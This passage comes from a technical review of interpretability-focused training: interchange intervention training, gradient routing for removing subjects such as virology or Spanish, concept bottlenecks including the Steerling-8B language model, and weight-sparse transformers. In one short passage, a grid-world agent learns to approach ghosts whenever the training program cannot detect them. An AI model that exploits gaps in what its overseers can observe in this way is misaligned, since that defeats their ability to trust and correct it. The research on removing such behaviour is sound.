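Let *M*(*b*, *s*) be the causal model's output for base *b* when *S* is set to the value it takes for source *s*. Let *N*(*b*, *s*) be the network's output for *b* when *C* is set to the activations it takes for *s*. The causal model is a causal abstraction of the network, under this alignment, if the two outputs agree for every pair of inputs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the general theory and compares neural networks to the weather or an economy, where a simpler description can summarise a huge number of interacting variables.

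Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned this definition into a training loss,

*L* = Σ ℓ(*N*(*b*, *s*), *M*(*b*, *s*)),

where the sum runs over pairs of inputs and ℓ is an ordinary measure of prediction error. Each training step adjusts the weights that lead to *C* twice, once for the base run and once for the source run. If the loss is zero for all pairs, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network, so this is a formal criterion. In practice the loss rarely reaches zero, and Geiger and colleagues report interchange accuracy, the percentage of swaps that give the right output.

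The paper's smallest example is a network that answers every input correctly but fails some of the swaps. It should output "true" only if two inputs are both 1. It adds two hidden numbers, each meant to carry one input, and outputs "true" if the total exceeds 1. At first the hidden numbers are 0.45*x*₁ + 0.05*x*₂ and 0.05*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂. For the input (1, 1) the total is 1.05, so the network correctly answers "true". If the first hidden number comes from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), the answer should still be "true", because both numbers are meant to carry a 1. But the total is only 0.95, so the network answers "false". It gets 26 of 32 swaps right (81.25%). A single training step on the loss raises this to 100% without changing any ordinary answer.

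A loss of zero guarantees the effect of *C* on the output, but not the form in which *C* holds the concept. In the addition example, *C* could store the first two numbers separately and leave later layers to add them. The swap would then replace 1 and 2 with 4 and 5, and the output would still be 12.

### The original results

The first experiments used networks that are small by current standards. In one task, the input was a square of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determined which of the other three the network had to name: the top-right one for 0 to 3, the bottom-left one for 4 to 6, and the bottom-right one for 7 to 9. The training data left out certain digits in certain positions, such as a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, and the test used these missing combinations. Geiger and colleagues aligned each digit with the matching quarter of an early layer in an image network.

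| Training method | Correct answers, training | Correct answers, test | Interchange accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| With labels for all four digits | 99.6% | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| With recombined pictures | 99.4% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Swaps within the same quarter | 99.4% | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| Swaps between any two quarters | 99.6% | 93.9% | 94.9% |

When the swaps stayed within the same quarter, interchange accuracy was 99.5% on the training data, but the network failed almost completely on the test. So a nearly perfect score on one set of inputs guarantees little about performance on others. Swaps between quarters probably helped because they can move the activations for a 2 from the bottom left to the top right, a combination the training pictures lacked. Recombining the pictures themselves has a similar effect and produced most of the gain.

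The choice of layer also mattered, since aligning the digits with layers closer to the output did not work. Each quarter therefore probably still holds strokes and edges early in the network, and later layers combine these into a digit. The criterion allows this for the same reason it allows *C* to store two separate numbers.

A language experiment gives better evidence that the loss changes a network's internal structure. BERT had to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and the designers assigned it a variable for how two corresponding phrases are related. When they placed the variable in the sixth layer or later, both the accuracy of BERT's answers and its interchange accuracy were close to 100%. Training on recombined sentences gave equally good answers but very low interchange accuracy. The loss had therefore produced a structure that BERT did not need for correct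 answers, although the only measure of that structure was interchange accuracy, which the loss trains.

The gains were smaller in a task where a program follows commands on a grid. When the test required movement in a new direction, models with ordinary training never produced the right sequence of actions. Models with interchange training produced it 0.3% of the time, and 14.7% of the time when the training also used labels for the variables.

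Recent applications are still fairly specialised. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses the method to forecast blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes. The designers have to assign a part of the network to each variable in a causal graph, and different assignments can give different results.

Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, replace the designers' causal model with another network. They start from a frozen classifier for combined images and text, such as one that detects offensive memes, and train a small language model to explain its decisions. A copy of the classifier's final part has to reach the same decision from the explanation. At each training step, they swap a random 20% of the neurons in both the original and the copy, and penalise any difference between their outputs. Adding this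 penalty and another on differences in weights improved the imitation in most cases. But the method copies whatever concepts the classifier already uses, and it does not swap neurons inside the language model that writes the explanation.

### When the map does the work

Interchange interventions can also help to interpret a network that is already trained. Researchers don't know in advance which neurons carry a variable, or whether single neurons carry it at all, so they search for an invertible map φ. They apply φ to a layer's activations, swap some of the resulting numbers between two runs, and convert the result back into activations with φ⁻¹. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses a linear map for the language model Llama. The model stays frozen while the map is trained to find a few perpendicular directions along which swaps have the effect that a proposed algorithm predicts.

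Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this search always has a solution if φ may be any invertible function. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
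- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The addition example shows roughly how such a map can pass the test by doing the addition itself, even if the network never computes the sum of the first two numbers. Since every input has its own activations, φ can map the activations for (1, 2, 3) to a representation that stores the sum of the first two numbers, 3, in one place and everything else in another. It can do the same for (4, 5, 6), where the sum is 9. The swap then combines the 9 with the rest of (1, 2, 3), and φ⁻¹ can map this combination to any activations that make the network output 12, such as activations close to those for (4, 4, 4).

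Sutter and colleagues found that training can produce maps of this kind. They used sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and a language model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm had a variable for the order in which the names appear. With a nonlinear map, interchange accuracy reached 100% even on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In a model with 410 million weights, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only started to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The score of a linear map rose roughly as the model improved at the task.

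These learned maps no longer worked when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, so testing on new names would have exposed this particular false match. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn one from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues also could not match one of their algorithms to a small network with any map they tried, which they attribute to the limited capacity of their nonlinear maps.

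Interchange intervention training avoids the problem because the designers choose the neurons in advance. This fixes the map, so only a change in the network's weights can improve the match. It also removes the freedom Braun and colleagues described to mix hidden activations, at least between the chosen neurons and the others. The designers must assume that their causal model is a workable way to do the task and that the chosen neurons can carry the variable at that point in the computation. The second assumption was false for the later layers of the digit network.

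A linear map leaves a little more freedom because it can rotate the activations. It cannot treat individual inputs as special cases, so it cannot do much of the computation itself. Researchers who use one must assume that the network encodes the variable linearly. As with a linear probe, a failed search does not show that the variable is absent. A successful one is not conclusive either, since linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task.

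Researchers still use nonlinear maps. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) learns one from pairs of prompts, one with a certain feature and one without it. Given the results of Sutter and colleagues, such a map is convincing only if it also works on prompts unlike those used to fit it.

### Routing the updates

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. The changes follow the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply parts of this gradient by a mask that depends on the example. If *a* is the activation of some neuron and *m* is the mask, the program replaces *a* with

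*m* · *a* + (1 − *m*) · stop(*a*),

where stop(*a*) is the same number as *a* but counts as a constant when the program computes the gradient. The total is always *a*, so the network's prediction does not change. Its derivative with respect to *a*, however, is *m*. With *m* = 1 the example trains the weights behind this neuron as usual, and with *m* = 0 it cannot train them through this neuron.

Their first demonstration was an autoencoder that compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. Digits 0 to 4 could update only the first 16 numbers, and digits 5 to 9 only the other 16. A penalty kept the numbers small. A separate network was then trained to reconstruct all digits from the second half. It succeeded with 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same blur for every picture of 0 to 4. This is a strong result because an autoencoder trained on only one group can normally reconstruct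 the other quite well.

They also trained a language model with 303 million weights so that, in 13 of its 20 layers, the word "California" could send updates through only one position in the activations. That position became associated with California, but also with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, whose updates they had not restricted. Adding a number to the value at that position made the model write about California.

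### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related data "absorption". They suggest that the labelled examples first create useful features in the chosen region, and that these features then help to predict related unlabelled examples. The errors on those examples would then be smaller, so the rest of the network would have less to learn from them.

With the usual loss for predicting words, the gradient at the correct word's output score has size 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives that word. If features in the chosen region raise *p* from 0.1 to 0.9, the gradient shrinks from 0.9 to 0.1. All weights, including those outside the region, then receive a weaker signal from that example.

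Absorption gives routing an advantage over deleting the labelled data. If a filter misses half of the texts on some topic, the network still learns the topic from those texts. With routing, the missed texts may instead strengthen the region that designers plan to remove.

In a test on virology, Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to a small region of a model with 700 million weights. Deleting the region also badly damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text, so they briefly retrained the model on such text, then tried to restore its virology knowledge by training on two virology examples. The loss on virology texts remained 0.182 above its original value, compared with 0.032 for ordinary text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the calculation barely changed the virology result, so the deletion had removed more than the ability to predict those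 tokens.

Routing can also separate behaviours. In a 5×5 grid, an agent could move to a diamond or a ghost. The training program could identify which one it had reached only some of the time, and the agent had information about when. With ordinary rewards, the agent learned to avoid ghosts when the program could identify them and to approach nearby ghosts when it could not. Cloud and colleagues instead gave the network one module for each goal and let each labelled episode update only the matching module. Using the diamond module alone worked better than the alternatives, even when the program could identify only 1% of the squares.

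### Leakage and model size

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much of the knowledge meant for one part of the network ends up in the rest. Their version of the method masks weight gradients instead of activation gradients. They trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and then tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. In each layer, they set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons for Spanish.

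| Data | During prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled Spanish | The whole network is active | Only the Spanish region |
| Labelled English | The Spanish region is off | Only the rest |
| Unlabelled | The whole network is active | All |

After training, the researchers set the Spanish region to zero and compared the model's loss on Spanish with that of ordinary models trained on known amounts of Spanish. In one run, the training data included 144 million unlabeled tokens of Spanish, and the remaining network was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage is the second number divided by the first, about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because an ordinary model learns fully from whatever the filter misses.

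In models with 64 million weights, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 as long as no more than 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage fell consistently as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, but this is a narrow range of small models. Spanish is also unusually easy to separate from English because the two languages share few words.

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly by measuring the gradients from unlabelled examples. Spanish text mostly updated the Spanish region, as the explanation predicts. But the rest of the network received updates of similar size from both languages, so gradient size alone does not explain why so little leaked.

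In a more realistic test, they removed biology knowledge from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The model had less biology knowledge left than models of the same general ability trained on filtered data. Restoring the lost knowledge took 350 steps of retraining, as many as for a model trained without biology and related subjects, but only 50 steps for a model whose knowledge was suppressed after training. Routing reduced computing efficiency by about 5%.

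Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, used larger models with a separate module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In their main experiment, texts on a subject always updated its module but updated the shared weights only half the time, because stricter separation makes the model worse at the subject even with its module on. A model's score was the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. With labels for only half of the data, removing a module left a score of 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Much of the remaining ability probably comes from general text, which teaches something about every subject.

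They also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. Larger models scored lower on a removed subject, and routing stayed close to filtering at every size. All the data had labels in these runs, and the scores of filtered models fell in the same way, so this trend does not show that absorption improves with size. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models learn mostly general language patterns, so removing a subject makes less difference to them. They ran each of the two largest sizes only once, and say that the absorption explanation still needs direct investigation.

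In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied routing at the largest scale so far, to reinforcement learning of a model with 8 billion weights and fine-tuning of one with 32 billion. They removed unwanted behaviour, including kinds that their detector could not recognise. But they found only weak evidence for absorption, and the gradients in their small test environments did not separate as clearly as in the Spanish experiment. One alternative explanation for the removal is that a model that already succeeds through a detectable kind of bad behaviour gains little by learning another. Routing also failed in some settings, such as when useful skills ended up in the region that they later deleted.

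*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) also applies routing, but to a model that is already trained. The model is a mixture of experts, in which a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, or experts. Texts on the unwanted subject update only a set of removable experts, general texts update only the original ones, and both update the routers. The removable experts are off for general texts, so the original experts learn to work without them and gradually lose what they had learned about the subject.

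### What the designer has to supply

Interchange intervention training requires a causal model that gives the right output after every swap. For addition, this model takes two lines. For the vault, designers would need to know what the camera would show if the diamond were gone but the rest of the scene stayed the same, even when a thief uses a trick they do not understand. They also have to choose suitable neurons. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) proposes a method that needs no such model, in which a program disturbs parts of a network and learns to predict the consequences. This can reveal which parts duplicate each other, but it does not give any part a meaning that the designers chose.

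Gradient routing needs only a region and labels for some of the data. In the virology experiment, a list of 20 tokens was enough. Cloud and colleagues found that the results depend heavily on the choice of data, region and mask. No theorem links the routed region to the intended concept, so the criterion is also informal. The region learns whatever helps with the labelled examples, so the one assigned to "California" came to include Oregon as well. Such a region usually holds a subject or a behaviour, and the method does not ensure that it holds a variable with definite values, such as the sum of two numbers.

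In the vault, designers could route the scenes that people can label and hope that absorption brings the more deceptive ones into the same region. The closest experiment is the grid with the diamond and the ghost, but its unlabelled squares differed from the labelled ones only in whether they were visible to the training program. A flawless fake picture might depend on features that no labelled scene had created.

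## Concept bottlenecks: supervising named concepts, up to language models

Gradient routing reserves part of a network for a subject but does not specify what that part will encode. A concept bottleneck is stricter because people list the concepts they want and label the training examples with them, and the network has to compute its answer from those concepts alone.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the network into two stages. The first, *g*, turns an input *x*, such as an X-ray of a knee, into a score for each concept, such as "bone spurs". The second, *f*, computes the answer, such as the severity of arthritis, from these scores. Both stages can train together on the joint loss

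*L*_task(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ Σⱼ *L*_concept(*g*ⱼ(*x*), *c*ⱼ),

where *y* is the right answer, *c*ⱼ is the label for concept *j*, and λ sets how much the concepts count. Designers can also train *g* first and then train *f* on its scores, or train *f* separately on the true labels. In the experiments of Koh and colleagues, all three versions were about as accurate as ordinary networks.

A person can correct such a network while it is in use. Suppose *f* computes severity as 2 × (bone spurs) + 1 × (narrowed joint), and an X-ray's scores are 0.1 and 0.9, so the severity is 1.1. A radiologist who sees a spur that the network missed can change the 0.1 to 1, which raises the severity to 2.9. An ordinary network can learn to predict the concepts as a side task. Koh and colleagues found that this improved accuracy, but changing those predictions does not change the network's answer.

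When *f* is linear, a concept's score multiplied by its weight gives that concept's contribution to the answer. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that only this second stage is transparent. The first is still an opaque network, so the explanation does not cover how the network arrived at the scores.

### Leakage

Suppose a network has to tell gulls from sparrows, and its only concept is "wing present". Every bird in the data has wings, so the label contains no information about the species. If the two species are equally common, a network that used only the label would be right half the time. But training can produce a score of 0.93 for gulls and 0.91 for sparrows. Both count as "wing present", so the concept accuracy is perfect, but the second decimal encodes the species. This extra information in the score is called leakage, and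 *f* can use it by computing 100 × score − 92, which is +1 for a gull and −1 for a sparrow.

The joint loss encourages this leak. With the usual cross-entropy loss, lowering the sparrows' score from 0.93 to 0.91 raises the average concept loss by about 0.011, while knowing the species can lower the task loss by up to log 2, or 0.69. The leak can therefore lower the joint loss unless λ is above about 64. Scores of 0.930 and 0.929 would raise the concept loss even less.

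Leakage also interferes with corrections. If someone confirms that a sparrow has wings by raising the wings score from 0.91 to 1, the result changes from −1 to +8 and the network misclassifies the sparrow as a gull.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as occurring when a score carries more information about the answer than the true concept does, here 1 bit instead of 0. A score can also leak information about other concepts, and *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) notes that this may help a model correct its own errors. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures how much more information the scores give about the answer once the yes-or-no concepts are known.

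Separate training alone does not prevent leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes networks that classified handwritten digits as odd or even with high accuracy, using the scores of concepts that carry little information about parity. This is possible because the scores are a compressed copy of the input and preserve some of its structure, which the second stage can exploit. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu (2021) checked which parts of the input the scores depended on and found that those parts did not correspond to anything meaningful.

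The surest way to prevent leakage is to train the concepts separately and round every score to 0 or 1. In the bird example this removes the leak, but accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Adding a concept such as "webbed feet" would restore it, but someone has to think of that concept and label it. Another option is to give the second stage information besides the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* reports that predicting from the bottleneck alone can substantially reduce performance, but it also classes such bypasses as a direct route for leakage.

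*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the concept scores with a written description of each image and trains a classifier on the text. This removes the decimal places in which scores can carry extra information, and nobody has to list the concepts in advance. However, the designers learn only after training which concepts the classifier relies on, and a caption could give away the answer by naming the species.

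A concept bottleneck is an informal criterion. Its structure guarantees that the answer depends only on the concept scores, but there is no theorem guaranteeing that an accurate score carries information only about its concept.

### A bottleneck for language models

Labelling a few dozen concepts is feasible for images of birds or knees, but a language model needs far more. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published in August by the company Guide Labs, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) used 33,732 concepts. Their main model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion weights. It learns by filling in hidden tokens and writes text in blocks of 64.

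Just before the output layer, a concept module splits the hidden state *h* at each token into three parts:

*h* = *k̂* + *û* + ε.

The known part *k̂* is the sum of the labelled concepts' learned directions, each multiplied by a score between 0 and 1. The unknown part *û* has the same form but uses about 101,000 unlabelled concepts. The remainder ε is whatever the first two parts miss. Because the output layer is linear, the output score of every possible token is also a sum of contributions from these three parts.

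Training minimises the weighted sum of four losses:

- The language-modelling loss is the error in predicting the hidden tokens.
- The concept loss compares the concept scores with the labels.
- The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to equal *h* minus the directions of the labelled concepts.
- The independence loss penalises covariance between the known and unknown parts, so that they do not encode the same things.

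The last two losses adjust only the unknown part. The labels apply to passages of about 150 tokens, not to single tokens. The concept loss therefore uses the probability that a concept occurs at least once in the passage, 1 − Π(1 − *k*ₜ), where *k*ₜ is the concept's score at token *t*. One high score can make this probability high, but so can many tiny ones. If a concept scores 0.01 at each of 150 tokens, the probability is 0.78.

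To limit leakage, the training program replaced the predicted scores with the true labels before the output layer. It did this every time at first, then about half the time, and had stopped by the end of a second, shorter training phase. From then on, the output layer received unrounded scores, and the language-modelling loss could train the model to encode extra information in them.

The remainder, ε, makes this a much looser bottleneck than the one for X-rays. Because ε is whatever the other two parts leave out, the three always add up to *h*. In normal use, the output layer therefore receives the same hidden state as it would without the module, and nothing in the architecture forces information through the named concepts. Only the losses and the random dropping of the remainder during training encourage this.

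*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier design that had no remainder. Madsen and colleagues tried leaving the remainder out again in a smaller comparison, but kept it because the model lost too much capability without it.

### Labels written by other models

Most of the 33,732 concepts came from an automated process. Madsen and colleagues divided 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages and had a language model, Mistral Small 3.1, tag each passage, which produced 14 million different tags. They grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, had the same model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. They then trained a smaller model to assign the concepts and used it to label the whole training corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens. About 38% of the concepts belong to science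 and 8% to medicine.

The labels fit their passages less well at each stage. A language model judge rated this fit from 1 (absent) to 5 (central). The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts derived from them 3.50, and the concepts assigned by the smaller model 2.94, or about "moderately present". In matched samples from the first two stages, people rated the labels about 0.4 higher than the judge did.

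Madsen and colleagues also checked whether the names made sense to people. For each of 100 concepts, people saw only the words that were unusually common in passages with that concept. The nine participants said that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, and that they did not in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 or less for names of similar but different concepts. This is good evidence that the names suit the labelled text, but it does not show that Steerling uses a concept the way people do.

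### The cost against ordinary models

Madsen and colleagues measured the concept module's overhead by training models with and without it over a thousandfold range of computation. They tested both models that fill in hidden tokens and the more common kind that predicts the next token. The module takes up about 89% of the weights at the 10-million-weight scale but only 4% in Steerling, because the list of concepts stays the same while the rest of the network grows.

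Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability adds a small, fixed penalty to the loss. The fitted curves do support the claim that the penalty doesn't grow. Ten times more computation lowered the loss of ordinary next-token models by about 13% and that of their concept versions by 15%. For models that fill in hidden tokens, the figures were 11% and 15%. Madsen and colleagues attribute the concept models' steeper improvement to the large module, which handicaps the smallest of them. If so, the curves are a poor guide to the exact penalty at 8 billion weights, and there was no ordinary model of that size, trained on the same data, to compare with Steerling. Steerling's loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 extrapolated from the smaller concept models.

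Comparisons with other developers' models reflect differences in data and computation as well as the accuracy lost to the module. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models released between 2023 and 2025 averaged from 48.2% (LLaMA2 7B) to 67.3% (OLMo 2 7B), but they used 2 to 16 times as much computation. LLaDA 8B, which also learns by filling in hidden tokens, scored 61.8%. The gap to the better models was wider after training to follow instructions. On a somewhat different set of six benchmarks, Steerling then averaged 33.6% and LLaDA 54.7%.

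So a model with the module can still become useful, and the module's performance penalty probably does not grow with scale. The size of that penalty at 8 billion weights is unknown.

### What improves with scale

Madsen and colleagues tracked four measures of interpretability, and all four improved with computation in the smaller models. They extrapolated to Steerling in two ways, from total computation alone and from the numbers of weights and training tokens separately. In the table, the concept share is the fraction of each prediction that comes from the known and unknown parts together. The name match is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the tokens a concept promotes fit its name.

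| Measure | Predicted from computation | Predicted from weights and tokens | Steerling | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept share (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Name match (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

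Steerling's independence loss was better than the first prediction, as Madsen and colleagues report, but much worse than the second, which fitted the small models better. Instruction training then raised the loss above both predictions. As models grow, the concept share is predicted to approach 1 under the first method but to level off at about 0.86 under the second, which would leave a lasting role for the remainder.

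The concept loss looks tiny mainly because nearly all of the 33,732 labels for any passage are "absent". In the test of the labelling model, passages had about eight labels each. At that rate, giving every concept the same small probability, whatever the text, would produce a loss of about 0.0023. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports a better indicator, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts. This means that a passage containing a concept scores higher for it than a passage without it 96.2% of the time. In the earlier design, Ismail and colleagues found that detection stayed about the same as models grew, so the evidence that it improves with scale is mixed.

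### How much of a prediction has a name

The concept share of 0.876 counts known (named) and unknown concepts together, leaving about 12% for the remainder, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction comes from the known ones. Suppose the known concepts contribute 2 to a token's output score, the unknown ones 5 and the remainder 1. The concept share is then 7/8, or 0.875, although the known concepts supply only a quarter of the score. The share would be the same if they supplied nothing and the unknown ones supplied 7. The reconstruction loss also trains the unknown part to capture everything the labels leave out, so we should expect a high share whether or not the model relies on its labels.

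The unknown concepts can still be meaningful. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) interprets each one by listing the tokens it promotes, and finds concepts for British spelling, typing errors, and the word "you" in six languages. On a coherence score calculated from the model's representations, the unknown concepts typically scored 0.20–0.30, compared with 0.35–0.45 for the known ones. A language model rated both kinds about equally crisp. But the designers do not choose the concepts for this part of the prediction in advance, so people have to work out what they mean after training, as they would with a sparse autoencoder on an ordinary model.

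The remainder may also matter more than its share suggests. Guide Labs found that removing it from the finished model had little effect on several benchmarks, but in the smaller comparison, a model trained without it was clearly less capable.

None of the four measures would reveal a leak like the one in the bird example. The concept loss barely penalizes small differences between high scores. The independence loss compares the known part with the unknown part, not with the label. The concept share counts leaked information as a contribution from concepts, and the name match uses a concept's direction but not its scores. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1, without letting the remainder compensate, would more directly test how much the predictions depend on the extra decimals.

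### Steering with a named concept

If a labelled concept works as its name suggests, strengthening it should make the model write about that subject. Madsen and colleagues tested this by adding the concept's direction to the hidden states in the later layers. Researchers steer ordinary models the same way, but they have to estimate the direction after training, whereas Steerling's weights already include it. A language model scored the resulting texts for 72 random concepts, giving 0 to 2 points for the concept's presence and 0 to 2 for writing quality.

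| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after the main training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the second training phase | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering clearly brought out the right concepts but made the writing worse, and a simple prompt did at least as well overall. After the main training, about a third of the concepts never became active in the bottleneck, however strongly Madsen and colleagues added those concepts' directions. So a model can have a labelled direction for a concept without responding when that direction is added.

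They therefore added steering exercises to the second phase. One extra loss rewarded a high score for the added concept, and another rewarded words typical of it. In a controlled comparison, the exercises raised the concept rating only from 1.21 to 1.24 but the quality rating from 0.99 to 1.14, with almost no change on ordinary benchmarks. The result is useful in practice, but it is weaker evidence than the earlier test of what the concept labels achieve, because the model now trains directly on something close to the test.

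### An outside test on medical messages

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to correct Steerling's mistakes, much as a radiologist would correct the concept "bone spurs". The model had to recognise which messages from patients described a hazard, such as a dangerous combination of drugs. It recognised 47 of 132 hazards in a set of messages written by one physician and labelled by three others. For each message, Basu and colleagues picked the 20 concepts most closely associated with that type of hazard and set their scores to a fixed value.

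The best of these settings was zero, which switches the hazard concepts off. It corrected 17 of the 85 misses but spoiled 25 of the 47 correct answers. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 and spoiled 29, and the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison was an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B, steered along a direction estimated after training. That corrected 19 of 79 misses and spoiled only 4 of 65 correct answers.

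This is weak evidence against the bottleneck, because Steerling was barely better than chance at the task to begin with. A model that can't do a task is a poor place to look for concepts that control it. Steerling recognised about 36% of the hazards. If its answers had been random at that rate, asking again would have corrected 36% of the misses and made 64% of the correct answers wrong. Switching off random concepts corrected 31% of the misses and made 62% of the correct answers wrong, so the changes may mostly reflect unstable answers.

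Basu and colleagues blame the concept scores, 99.92% of which were below 0.01. But with 33,732 concepts, that leaves about 27 higher scores per message, which is reasonable if only a few concepts apply. They also describe the concepts as medical, although only about 8% are. The scores of the selected hazard concepts are more informative. Their average was almost the same when Steerling recognised a hazard (0.053) as when it missed one (0.051), so these concepts did not track whatever decided its answers.

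The test still shows that naming a score after a concept does not guarantee that a person can control the model by changing that score. No one has yet run a comparable experiment that corrects individual concepts in a version of Steerling that does its task well.

### Other concept-based language models

Other recent designs avoid training a language model from scratch. *Concept Layers* (2025) inserts a layer into a finished model and picks the concepts automatically from an ontology, an organised catalogue of concepts. It finds a direction for each concept by running the model on the concept's name, its definition or related texts. In a credit-approval example, a user can turn down "politics" before the hidden state continues through the network. This takes much less work than labelling a trillion tokens, but the model's representation of the word "politics" may differ from whatever politically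 relevant information it uses when it processes an application.

*CLMN* (2025) also starts from a trained language model, but it adds concept representations to the model's original features instead of replacing them. Like Steerling's remainder, this protects accuracy because information can reach the answer without passing through a concept.

Madsen and colleagues describe two more alternatives. Sun and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT propose concepts for particular tasks, such as sorting news into world, sport, business and technology. A short list is easier for people to check, but it covers only the task it was made for. PRISM, a design from 2026, replaces named concepts with learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples, and builds each prediction from a few of them. A user can read those examples to see what a prototype stands for, but the designer can't choose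 which prototypes the model learns.

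## Sparse weights: limiting the connections between neurons

Researchers at OpenAI have tested a criterion that limits how many connections each neuron has, in the hope that people can work out what the network is doing from the few that remain. Unlike a concept bottleneck, this doesn't require a list of concepts or labelled data for each one.

### Superposition

Many neurons in an ordinary network respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features cannot all have their own neuron. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents, such as a colour or the past tense.

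*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of three colours and two neurons. The network could space the colours evenly around a circle, with red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to every colour, with the same activation for green and blue. A later layer can still detect red by multiplying the two activations by red's coordinates and adding the results. This gives 1 for red and −0.5 for the other colours, and a ReLU turns the −0.5 into 0. If red and green appear together, the activations add to (0.5, 0.87), and the detectors for each colour correctly give 0.5 for red, 0.5 for green and 0 for blue. But if all three appear, the activations cancel out and the information is lost.

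Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated it in small networks, which stored more features in the same number of dimensions as the features became rarer. The disentanglement research on balls and lamps, by contrast, generally assumes no more factors than dimensions, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) points out.

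In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) measured how much neurons mix features in a small language model trained on children's stories. They allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at once, which gave most neurons a recognisable meaning, such as loud noises. They then trained an ordinary layer to do the same job, and each of its neurons mixed the features of about 150 of the original neurons. At that rate, a single weight between two ordinary neurons could affect 22,500 (150 × 150) pairs of features.

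### Training with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made nearly all of a network's weights zero in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Spreading a concept over many neurons requires many connections, so limiting the connections favors keeping each concept in a few neurons. No theorem guarantees that these will be the concepts the designer intends, so the criterion is informal.

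They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 to predict the next token of Python code. After each ordinary training step, the program keeps the largest weights by magnitude in every weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. Training starts with all weights in use, and the share kept usually falls steadily over the first half. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is left. The program still computes updates for the weights at zero, so a connection can return if its update is large enough.

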